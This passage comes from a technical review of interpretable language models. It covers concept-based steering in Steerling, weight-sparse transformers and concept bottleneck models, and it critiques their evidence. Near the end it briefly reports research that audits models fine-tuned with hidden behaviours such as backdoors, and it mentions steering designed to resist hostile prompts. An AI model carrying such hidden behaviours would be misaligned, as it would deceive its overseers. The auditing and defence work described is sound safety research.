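The first part, k̂, comes from the known concepts, which have names. Each has a learned vector K_i and an activation k_i between 0 and 1. The second part, û, has the same form but comes from about 100,000 unknown concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual, ε, is whatever remains of h after subtracting the other two. If W_y is the output vector for word y, the word's score is:

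ℓ_y = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

In an invented example, the model is about to write "lease". A concept for tenancy law has an activation of 0.8, and the dot product of its vector with the output vector for "lease" is 5, so the concept adds 4 to that word's score. Other known concepts add 1, unknown concepts add 2 and the residual adds 0.5, for a total of 7.5. Setting the tenancy concept to zero at this point lowers the score to exactly 3.5. In the final model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute to any one word.

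### Amplifying and suppressing a concept

To amplify a concept, Steerling adds its direction, e_c = K_c / ‖K_c‖, to the hidden state at every blank position, in every layer from a chosen one onward:

h ← h + γ e_c

The strength γ is set separately for each concept so that every concept has the same largest direct effect on any word's score. Because the change is made before the three-way split, the remaining transformer layers process it too. The split therefore can't be used to predict the final effect, although it could be when the tenancy concept was edited at the last step.

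Suppression pushes the hidden state the opposite way and also lowers the scores of words that the concept favours:

ℓ_v ← ℓ_v − s × max(0, W_v · e_c)

Here s is the suppression strength. Without the "max", the formula would raise the score of every word that points away from the concept. When Madsen and colleagues left it out for a concept about academic publishing, the formula promoted unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints".

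Dense models can also be controlled without prompts, by adding a direction to their hidden states. Madsen and colleagues write that such control is "not possible in other existing models", but the same part of their paper calls this technique well established and cites several papers that use it in dense models. Their narrower claim is that those methods have to estimate a concept's direction after training, whereas Steerling already uses K_c to make its predictions.

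That could make steering more dependable. But after the main training run, on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), about a third of the tested concepts never activated, however strongly the researchers injected them. They concluded that the model had not learned to respond to injected concepts because its training had never included any. They then trained it to activate the injected concept and to favour words associated with it. In a comparison where only this step differed, the combined steering score rose from 1.088 to 1.189 out of 2, with almost no change on general benchmarks.

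### The company's tests

*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, February 2026) tested 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. Another language model judged how strongly each text expressed the concept and how well written it was. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the quality score from 1.633 to 1.371.

The test compared steered Steerling only with unsteered Steerling. A general prompt is unlikely to produce text about tenancy law, so the unsteered score was bound to be near zero. The test shows that injection changes the subject of the text and moderately lowers its quality. It can't show whether simply asking for the subject would have worked as well, or whether steering can correct a mistake.

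The August paper added a prompting condition, in which the researchers put the concept's name and description before the prompt. They tested 72 concepts and scored each text from 0 to 2. A method that does well on one score and badly on the other gets a low harmonic mean.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| After main training, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
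| After main training, prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After main training, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After further training, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting, but prompting scored higher overall because it produced much better-written text. After further training, steering nearly matched the earlier prompting score. The training also improved the model's general abilities, so prompting may have improved too, but the paper has no prompting result for the later model.

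A safety test in Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) comes closer to fixing a real fault. The company gave Steerling harmful requests, for example about weapons and self-harm, and counted how often it complied. Suppressing the concepts behind harmful answers and copying in the concept activations of a refusal reduced the rate of harmful answers from 80% to 29%.

Guide Labs compared steering Steerling with fine-tuning LLaMA-8B, a dense model, on 10,000 corrective examples, and reports that steering had the larger effect. But the two models differed in architecture, training data and probably how often they complied with harmful requests to begin with. Fine-tuning Steerling on the same examples would have been a fairer comparison. Guide Labs also reports no test on harmless requests. A model that refused every request would give no harmful answers, so the result doesn't show that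 steering left other behaviour unchanged.

The same post describes tracing harmful outputs to particular training documents. Madsen and colleagues explain more carefully in the August paper that the system finds training text similar to an output and does not establish that the text caused it. If those documents were deleted and the model retrained, it might still produce the same output.

The August paper also tracks four interpretability metrics: how well the model detects labelled concepts, how little the known and unknown parts overlap, how much of each score comes from concepts instead of the residual, and how well the words a concept favours match its name. It reports that all four improve as models grow. But they are proxies, and two of them barely changed when steering improved. When a third of the tested concepts didn't respond to injection, the concepts' share of the score was already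 0.851 and the match with their names was 3.73 out of 5. After the training that improved steering, these were 0.876 and 3.77.

### Whether the named concepts do the work

A forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, objects to training the model on concept labels at all. Its author suspects that the model could look interpretable by producing the labels that training rewards, even if the labelled concepts have no causal effect on its decisions.

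The best reply is that the concept model splits a word's score exactly into terms, so removing a known concept's term is guaranteed to change the score by a known amount. A linear probe on a dense model offers no such guarantee, because it may detect information that the model never uses.

This reply is weaker than it appears, because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over, so the three parts would add up to h even if the concept vectors were meaningless. An analyst could split a dense model's last hidden state just as exactly into a sparse autoencoder's features plus its reconstruction error. The important quantity is how much of the prediction passes through the named concepts.

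To keep the residual small, Madsen and colleagues penalise it and randomly switch it off during training. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that concepts supply over 84% of the contribution to each word, and that removing the residual has only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is good evidence that the model's predictions rely mainly on the concept module. But in a smaller trial, removing the residual from the design reduced capability enough that the researchers kept it.

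The 84% can also mislead, because it includes the unknown concepts, which have no supervised names, and ignores whether contributions are positive or negative. If the known concepts add 5 to a score, the unknown ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the formula attributes 10/11, or 91%, of the contribution to concepts, even though they cancel out and the whole score comes from the residual.

Even a concept with a real effect may have a misleading name. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. The split would still predict the effect of removing the concept, but whoever removed it wouldn't know they were also removing information about gender. The researchers did have people rate how well each of their names fitted a set of characteristic words. The names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people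 had written. These ratings support the concept list, but they don't test what the model's own variables encode.

### What dense models can do

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest early comparison of steering methods for dense models. It steered two sizes of Gemma 2 toward 500 concepts while the models answered ordinary instructions. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency, and the steering score is the harmonic mean of the three. The paper also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

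| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tunes a small change to activations) | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (learns one direction from labelled examples) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

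Difference of means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, then adds the result to the model's activations. This simple method beat sparse autoencoders at both tasks, while prompting and fine-tuning beat every other method at steering.

The linear probe was nearly the best method for detecting concepts but one of the worst for steering. Choosing a better feature from the sparse autoencoder greatly improved detection but didn't help steering. A direction that detects a concept well may therefore be poor at changing it, which is a reason to test debugging and editing separately.

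Wu and colleagues partly blame the autoencoders' poor results on their automatic labels, which often described single words and missed broader ideas. Guide Labs adapted the same protocol for Steerling, but the autoencoders' scores can't be compared with Steerling's because Steerling's score leaves out relevance to an instruction, and the concepts and prompts were different.

Sparse autoencoders have done better at removing an unwanted cue from a classifier. Marks, Rager and colleagues introduced SHIFT for this purpose in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They trained a classifier on a language model's activations to tell professors' biographies from nurses', but all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. They found the sparse features that most affected the classifier's output, read examples of text that activated each one, and switched off those that seemed related to gender.

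This greatly reduced the classifier's reliance on gender. Retraining it with those features switched off brought its accuracy close to that of a classifier trained on balanced data. SHIFT also outperformed a concept bottleneck classifier on the same task, a small direct comparison that favours the dense model with a post hoc tool. However, the researchers themselves judged the features, and the task had one obvious flaw. Chanin's audit also found that an automated score derived from this procedure was unreliable.

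Sparse autoencoders may be more useful for choosing where to edit a model's weights than for making the edit. In *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection*, Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3, a dense 4-billion-parameter model, on number theory problems. They recorded the change in its weights, ΔW, and tried three ways of adding it back to the original model.

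Adding ΔW to all 34 layers produced no significant gain in any of seven areas of mathematics. Keeping only the part of ΔW that lined up with number theory features in a sparse autoencoder discarded about 97% of the change by size, and again produced no significant gain. The third method used the autoencoder only to pick the 14 layers with the most specialised features, and added the full ΔW to those layers. Accuracy on number theory rose from 29.6% to 39.4%, and five of the seven areas improved significantly.

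The filtering may have failed because a sparse autoencoder describes patterns in activations, while ΔW is a change in weights. That problem would be specific to this kind of edit and wouldn't rule out steering with sparse features. The layer selection was also fragile. A slightly stricter cut-off left 11 layers and produced no significant gains, while a hand-picked band of middle layers improved three areas. The experiment also added a skill rather than removing a flaw.

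### Steerling and a dense model on the same clinical task

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), a team outside Guide Labs, tested both approaches on the same errors in *Interpretability without actionability*. They gave Steerling and Qwen 2.5 7B, a dense model, 400 patient messages and case descriptions. Physicians had judged that 144 of them described a hazard needing attention, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Steerling detected 51 of these and Qwen 65.

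The researchers then tried to correct the misses without losing the hazards the models had already caught. For Steerling, they changed the 20 concepts whose activations differed most between detected and missed hazards. For Qwen, they tried sparse autoencoder features and a vector that pointed from the average missed hazard to the average detected one. They ran Steerling's edits on all 400 cases, but counted its corrected and lost hazards only among the 132 that a physician had written for the study.

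| Model and edit | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to high values from detected cases | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, vector at strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
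| Qwen, vector at strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Editing Steerling's hazard concepts did more harm than good and was not significantly better than editing random ones (p = 0.84). Switching hazard concepts off also corrected about as many misses as turning them up, which is odd because the two edits should have had opposite effects if the concepts worked as their selection implied. The result supports the worry raised in the forum post, at least for this task.

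Some of the changes may be noise, so the result doesn't settle the matter. Basu and colleagues generated the original answers with random sampling, and they mention switching to repeatable generation only for some of the Qwen experiments. If they kept sampling with Steerling, many answers could have changed without any edit, and a second unedited run would have shown how many. They also replaced concept activations directly, whereas Guide Labs usually steers by adding a concept's direction in earlier layers. Information about a hazard could still have reached the answer through the unknown concepts or the residual.

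The models differed in other ways. Qwen had been trained to follow instructions, but the version of Steerling released by then had not. The paper describes Steerling's concepts as medical, but the list also covers law, philosophy, technology and many other subjects, so Steerling may have had few concepts suited to the task.

The results for Qwen also have problems. Basu and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoder on only 62,662 tokens, and about 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active at once, which is not very sparse. Neither the chosen features nor random ones changed any outcomes, even at double strength, so the edit may have been too weak. The vector did much better, but the researchers computed it from the same cases they tested it on. At strength 1, a random direction corrected seven misses, two more than the vector did. The counts in the table exclude harmless messages, where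 stronger steering could cause false alarms.

The paper's title refers to "near-perfect internal representations" because a linear probe on Qwen's activations separated hazards from harmless cases with a score of 0.982, where 0.5 is chance. But a physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. Knowing only whether a case was written by a physician or was a real message would give a score of about 0.83. The probe may therefore have relied partly on writing style, and its score may overstate how well Qwen's activations represent the hazards.

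*Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (Yang, 2026) cites this study as evidence that a single readable layer isn't enough to trace a bad output to its cause. Yang argues for models with several readable steps, but reports no experiments. Basu and colleagues tested whether edits corrected errors, not whether a person could trace an error to its cause.

### A steering channel built in during training

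One recent comparison controls better for differences between models. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) built language models called MANCELLE that receive steering instructions separately from the text. During training, a second network, the encoder, receives a list of which features are present or absent in the next stretch of text. The main network uses the encoder's output to predict the words. The text can't change the encoder's output, so a hostile prompt can't overwrite the instructions.

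Castillo and colleagues compared a 400-million-parameter version of MANCELLE with an ordinary model of the same size, trained with the same recipe. They report that MANCELLE responded better to steering and was more resistant to prompts designed to undo it. This is good evidence that control can be stronger when researchers build it in from the start. It is weaker evidence that such models are easier to read, because the network that generates the text is as opaque as any other.

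The list of features also came from a post hoc tool, a sparse autoencoder trained on a dense Gemma model. The researchers took 65,536 features from it, discarded about three quarters of them, and grouped the rest by meaning. Their largest model, with 3 billion parameters, uses 844 of these groups, each described in plain language.

Those descriptions were a poor guide to steering. The researchers matched a one-sentence request to the groups with the most similar descriptions, then compared the result with steering settings fitted to labelled examples. The similarity was 0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match. A correction learned from other concepts raised it to 0.41. The matching method may explain some of the mismatch, but someone who chose which features to turn up by reading their descriptions would often have chosen badly.

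## Language models trained with sparse weights or sparse activations

The Backpack and Steerling add readable parts to a language model. Another approach mostly keeps the ordinary transformer design but removes nearly all the connections inside it. Wong and colleagues did something similar to the final layer of a finished network. A team at OpenAI trained whole language models this way in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, hoping that neurons with only a few connections would be easier to trace.

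### Training with almost every weight at zero

A transformer's layers pass information through a shared list of numbers for each token. Each position in the list is called a channel. In a dense model, every neuron can read from and write to every channel, so the model can spread one concept across hundreds of them.

OpenAI's method adds a step to ordinary training. After each update, it sets all but the largest weights in each matrix, by absolute value, to zero. A zeroed weight can become non-zero again if a later update makes it large enough. The method keeps every weight at first, then gradually lowers the share it keeps over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 ends up non-zero. The models also set about three quarters of their activations to zero.

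The team trained these models on Python code. Most had eight layers and a context length of 256 tokens. At a fixed width, keeping fewer weights led to smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the same number of non-zero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. Training these sparse models takes far more compute than training dense models of similar ability.

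### Cutting out a circuit

The researchers wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing some code. In one, it closes a string with a single or double quotation mark. In another, the correct choice depends on whether a variable was defined earlier in the code as a set or a string.

To find the circuit for a task, a program gives every node an on/off switch. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a shared channel. If x is a node's activation, x̄ its average over the training text and m its switch (1 for on, 0 for off), the pruned model uses:

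x′ = m x + (1 − m) x̄

A node that is off therefore stays at its average and can't respond to the input. The program looks for the switches that minimise:

task loss + k × (number of nodes left on)

The constant k sets the penalty for keeping a node. The program then finds the smallest set of nodes that reaches a loss of 0.15, equivalent to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

The main comparison counts edges, the non-zero weights that connect the remaining nodes. Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with similar pretraining loss. When the researchers instead switched off the circuit and left everything else on, the model did badly at the task.

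The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine edges. One channel detects that a token is an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first channel to find the opening mark and copies the second channel's value to the end of the string.

The sixteenfold difference is in circuit size, which the paper calls "only a proxy for interpretability". So the team also chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, spending about a day on each. One of the circuits led the team to predict where the model would fail.

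### A failure predicted from the bracket circuit

In the bracket task, the model reads an unfinished Python list and has to close it with "]" or, if it is inside a list within a list, with "]]". The researchers concluded that it does this in three steps:

1. An open bracket activates a few channels that work as bracket detectors.
2. An attention head averages the detectors' signal over all the tokens so far. Attention heads can give some tokens more weight than others, but this one weights them almost equally.
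3. A second head compares the average with a threshold. If the average is high enough, it promotes "]]".

If v_t is the detector's value at token t and n is the number of tokens, the second step computes:

d = (1/n) Σ v_t

The model needs the list's nesting depth, but d also depends on the length of the text. In an invented example, the detector is 1 at an open bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15.

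| Text | Open brackets | Tokens | d | Model's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | ] | ] |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | ]] | ]] |
| Nested list with a longer inner list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | ] | ]] |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 12 | 0.25 | ]] | ] |

The researchers predicted both kinds of mistake, and both occurred. A code comment with unmatched brackets made the model close a flat list with "]]". On long nested lists, the model wrongly predicted "]", and the mistakes followed the strength of the averaged signal. This happened in both the complete model and the pruned circuit. The long-list failure also appeared in dense models of similar ability.

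This counts as debugging because the researchers worked out a flaw and its cause from the model's internals and then confirmed it. They found the same failure in dense models, which suggests that small sparse models could be used to look for faults that larger or less readable models might share.

This result doesn't show that the sparse model was necessary, because nobody tried to find the fault by studying the dense model. Someone with post hoc tools might have found it that way, and a programmer with no tools might have found it by trying longer and longer lists. The dense models may also fail for a different reason, since the researchers matched the mistakes to an averaged signal only in the sparse model.

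The team didn't try to repair the flaw. The example suggests that a small edit wouldn't be enough. The short flat list and the long nested list both give d = 0.10 but need different answers, so moving the threshold to fix one would break the other. The model would need some other way to keep track of depth.

The researchers also knew which behaviour to study, because they had written the task. According to the paper, tracing the bracket circuit without task-specific data would probably be difficult. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the simplified description have another 1,217. The researchers are more hopeful about the quotation-mark circuit, whose four main components have only 41 connections, nine of which the circuit uses. An analyst looking for an unknown flaw would often face a circuit more like the bracket one.

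This example would suit a direct comparison in which analysts look for inputs that make a model close brackets incorrectly, but the 2026 follow-up studies measured other things.

### Pruned circuits can suggest bugs that aren't there

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on simple English stories. On two of three tasks, sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

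Drori then tested whether the pruned circuits describe what the complete model does. In one test, Drori ran the pruning program on a nonsense task, in which a sentence about a man continues with "is" and one about a woman with "when". The program found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, so it can assemble a working circuit for something the model never learned to do. The ordinary pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

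Another test used unfinished sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", meaning Leo. The two people had different genders in every example used for pruning, so a circuit could get the right answer either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. These rules give different answers when both people have the same gender.

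Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits got the same-gender sentences completely wrong, although the full model got 81% of them right. Someone debugging the model from one of these circuits would report a serious gender bug that the model doesn't have.

The bracket result avoids this problem because the researchers checked their prediction on the unpruned model. Drori's circuits may also be less faithful than OpenAI's, because Drori set the switched-off nodes to zero rather than their averages. Drori chose zero because it made the circuits smaller, but later thought averages might have been better. With averages, even the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes.

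Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training. But the sixteenfold comparison depends on pruning both models, and Drori suggests repeating it with a pruning method that produces more faithful circuits.

### Using a sparse model to change a dense one

The OpenAI team also tried to use a sparse model to understand an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model alongside "bridges", which translate activations between the two models before each attention or MLP step. The training rewards accurate translations. It also rewards mixtures of the two models, which switch from one to the other partway through, for making the same predictions as the dense model.

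To change the dense model's behaviour, the researchers choose a readable channel in the sparse model. They measure its activation a on the current text and its activation a* on a text with the opposite property. They then add this to the dense model's activations:

s (a* − a) b

Here b is the direction in the dense model that the bridge assigns to the channel, and s is a strength between 0 and 1.

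The test used one four-layer dense model and a different four-layer sparse model for each of two tasks. Changing the channel for the type of quotation mark made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. Changing a channel that records whether a line began with a word such as "while" had a smaller effect, making the dense model more likely to put a colon after "return True".

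This is an edit to a dense model, guided by a transparent one. But the researchers edited only two channels, which they chose by hand, and they changed the model's activations on particular texts rather than its weights. They didn't compare the edit with simpler steering methods such as difference of means, which could produce a direction for single and double quotation marks without a sparse model.

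*Sparse Weight Decomposition* avoids training a second model altogether. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, take a weight matrix W from a finished dense model and approximate it as the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ A B

The numbers passed from A to B become the new nodes, and each has only a few connections. On models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, this produced circuits with fewer edges than other post hoc methods whose replacements were equally faithful to the original. If the results hold more widely, sparse connections may offer some of their benefits without training a sparse model. Yan and colleagues also judge success by circuit size, so their evidence relies on the same kind of proxy.

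### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit covers only the task that the researchers chose. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead tried to explain single weights across all the text a model handles. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short rules describing those places. For example, one rule might be that the weight matters just after an opening quotation mark.

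To test a rule, they keep the weight only where the rule applies and set it to zero everywhere else. If L₀ is the original loss, L_∅ the loss with the weight removed everywhere and L_f the loss in this test, then:

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L_∅ − L₀)

The inverse is the same quantity calculated with the weight kept only where the rule doesn't apply. The rule's score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse.

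For example, suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. Keeping the weight only where the rule applies reduces the rise to 0.002, so recovery is 0.8. Keeping it only where the rule does not apply leaves a rise of 0.009, so the inverse is 0.1. The score is 0.8, which is above the cut-off of 0.75, so the rule passes. A rule also fails if it applies to more than half of the text, because a rule that broad explains very little.

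The table gives the share of sampled non-zero weights that have a passing rule. The last column shows results for the strictest test, which requires the rule to work reliably across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% ± 3.9 | 35.3% ± 3.9 | 15.0% ± 1.7 |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% ± 1.5 | 17.2% ± 1.4 | 9.6% ± 1.1 |
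| Drori's dense model | 13.2% ± 1.4 | 9.0% ± 1.2 | 1.5% ± 0.6 |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% ± 0.9 | 5.0% ± 0.6 | 0.4% ± 0.3 |

The two models from Drori make the best comparison because they have the same architecture and training data. On the strictest test, the share of weights that can be explained is about six times as large in the sparse model as in the dense one. But about 85% to 90% of the non-zero weights in the sparse models have no reliable rule, so a fault could easily involve weights that nobody can explain. Even where a rule exists, it describes when a weight matters, and someone editing the model would also need to know what the weight does in those cases.

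### Sparse activations and known parts

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited the number of active neurons instead of weights. Their main model, trained on short children's stories, has five layers with 8,192 MLP neurons each and keeps only the eight most active in each layer for any token.

The description score measured how accurately GPT-4o-mini predicted when 100 randomly chosen neurons would activate. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model, 60.5% for a dense model with equal loss, and 66.7% for a dense model with the same number of neurons. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

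Because the two models have equal loss, this is one of the fairer comparisons, but the score is still a proxy for readability. The sparse model also has eight times as many neurons as the dense model, so someone checking every description would have much more to read.

Researchers can also use the model's neurons to test post hoc tools. In a normal dense model, nobody knows whether the features a sparse autoencoder finds are the parts the model really uses. Researchers can check the features in this model because the output of an MLP layer is a sum of at most eight known vectors. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on that output and measured how closely its features matched the known vectors, where 1 means the same direction. The average was 0.465, compared with 0.709 for a transcoder, a similar tool that learns to predict the layer's output from its input.

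An analyst using the sparse autoencoder would often have seen features quite different from the model's real parts. In a dense layer trained to copy the sparse one, each neuron mixed the roles of about 150 sparse neurons. It would be useful to plant a fault in the model and see whether people could still find it with the autoencoder's features.

### Pruning an image model after training

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether deleting most of a dense model's weights after training makes the model easier to understand. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies photographs.

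The remaining weights did fall into more separate groups. Zhang then extracted a circuit for each of 100 ImageNet classes, using a pruning method similar to OpenAI's but with some of its weaknesses corrected. The circuits had to reproduce the model's decisions, including its mistakes, and Zhang compared only circuits that did this equally well.

The dense model's circuits contained an average of 15.0% of its 74,160 nodes, or about 11,000. Circuits in the models pruned with Zhang's main method were larger by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points. These circuits contained far fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights from the whole model. Additional training without pruning also made the circuits slightly larger, so Zhang argues that these comparisons need a dense model with the same extra training.

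This raises a question about OpenAI's result, which also counts connections. A model with very few nonzero weights will tend to have circuits with few connections, even if people have just as many nodes to understand. However, Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits on two tasks, so counting connections probably doesn't explain the whole difference. OpenAI's models were also much sparser than DeiT-III and were trained to be sparse from the start, whereas DeiT-III had already learned its task with dense weights.

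Zhang did test one repair, by removing 70% of a dense model's weights without any further training and then restoring some that had belonged to one class's circuit in the original model. This reversed most of the damage to that class, far more than restoring the same number of weights elsewhere did. The circuit could therefore be used to locate the damage, even though the network wasn't designed to be interpretable. But the repair requires a copy of the undamaged weights, which someone fixing an ordinary training flaw wouldn't have.

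### Dense neurons may be more readable than people thought

Several studies in 2026 disputed an assumption behind much of the case for sparse training, that a dense model's neurons are too mixed up to interpret. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost perfectly how Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary dense model, chooses between singular and plural verbs. These circuits were as small and accurate as those built from sparse autoencoder features.

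Earlier studies found much larger circuits in dense models partly because they measured the MLP's output, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed. Measuring the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method for estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap. This weakens the case for sparse autoencoders more than the case for sparse training, because the OpenAI team had already measured individual neurons in its dense model and still found the sixteenfold difference.

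In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the dense model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is a neuron's positive or negative activations, taken separately. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The new estimate comes from preliminary checks, and Cammarata says it depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

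*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, used AI agents to describe neurons in another Qwen model by running experiments on them. The descriptions predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text. This is higher than the 86.6% for Korznikov's sparse model, but the tests, the models and the effort put into the descriptions all differed. The result still suggests that better descriptions might have raised the dense model's score in Korznikov's comparison.

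Tigges and colleagues also switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models and found that most had to keep a larger share of their neurons active. The largest Gemma 3 model had to keep 21.5% of its neurons for each token, compared with 37.9% for the smallest. But because the largest model has many more neurons, it needed about 20 times as many in total. An analyst tracing a single prediction would have more neurons to examine in the larger model, even if every one were perfectly interpretable.

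These findings are compatible with the very low share of dense weights that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could explain, because a neuron may have a clear function even if each of its many weights contributes only a little. An article in Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, describes another problem, called interference weights. These are useless or even harmful connections between readable parts, which arise because the parts share a limited number of channels. Some connect parts that are never active together, so someone reading the weights could mistake them for a mechanism. Sparse training addresses interference more directly than better descriptions of neurons do.

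Shone and Dunlap (2026) measured what neurons add to a model's predictions in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can still do different jobs at different times. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so being able to interpret the neurons doesn't make a fact easy to edit.

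Their second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), comes closer to debugging than most of the work on sparse models. It examines dense models fine-tuned to have hidden behaviours, such as a backdoor, and reports that reading neurons helped an auditor find those behaviours. Steering models through their neurons also worked about as well as methods that require extra training. The auditor compares each neuron with the same neuron before fine-tuning, which helps show what changed. Someone looking for a flaw from the original training, like the bracket failure, would have no earlier version to compare the model with.

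## Flaws that transparent models keep or hide

Researchers at OpenAI found a flaw that nobody had planted by reading the bracket circuit. Other flaws are harder to find or remove, even in a transparent model. Sometimes the model keeps using a flaw that people can see. A readable part can also have a name or picture that doesn't match what it responds to. Most transparent networks still contain ordinary opaque layers, and a flaw can be hidden there.

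### A shortcut in plain sight

In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) trained several concept models to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. The concepts were the digit's number and its colour. Every odd digit in the training images was green, so the models could use colour as a shortcut. In the test images, every even digit was green instead.

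All the models learned to use colour as a shortcut and did badly on the test images. In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, this shortcut is easy to see because colour is a named concept that feeds directly into the answer. But the model would keep using colour until someone removed that link.

The researchers then corrected one concept at a time, replacing the model's prediction with the true value. Correcting the colour had no effect in any model, probably because the models had already predicted it correctly. The fault was in the link from colour to the answer, which correcting a concept doesn't change.

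Correcting the number helped most in the researchers' own model, C²BM, where accuracy rose to about 90%. C²BM connects its concepts in a diagram of causes and effects. An algorithm first drew the diagram from the training data and included a link between colour and the answer. A language model then classified the link as not causal, and the program deleted it. The other models kept the link, so colour could still lead to a wrong answer after someone had corrected the number.

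The 90% overstates how well the repair worked, since anyone who can supply the number already knows whether it is odd. Without corrections, C²BM failed like the other models, presumably because the network that processes the image had learned to use colour when predicting the number. Deleting the link removed the shortcut only from the readable part of the model, leaving it in the opaque part below.

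The diagram's benefit is clearer in a test on celebrity photographs, which used an invented hiring task where the manager counted attractive people as better qualified. Fixing the "qualified" concept at a set value stopped attractiveness from affecting C²BM's hiring decision. In a concept bottleneck model with a linear final layer, the same change raised the effect of attractiveness from 12.3% to 21.9%. Every concept in that model feeds directly into the answer, so fixing one doesn't block the others.

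### A concept score that carries more than its name

When a concept bottleneck model predicts "black bill", it usually produces a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. As *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* points out, training makes the score predict its concept but doesn't stop it from carrying other information, which researchers call leakage.

As an invented example, suppose a model has to tell crows from ravens using only the concept "black bill". Both species have black bills, so the concept is useless for this task. During training, however, the model has learned to give crows a slightly higher score than ravens. It then computes:

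crow score = 10 × (black bill) − 8

It answers "crow" if the result is above zero and "raven" otherwise.

| Bird | "Black bill" score | Crow score | Answer | Answer if someone sets "black bill" to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | 0.9 | 1 | Crow | Crow |
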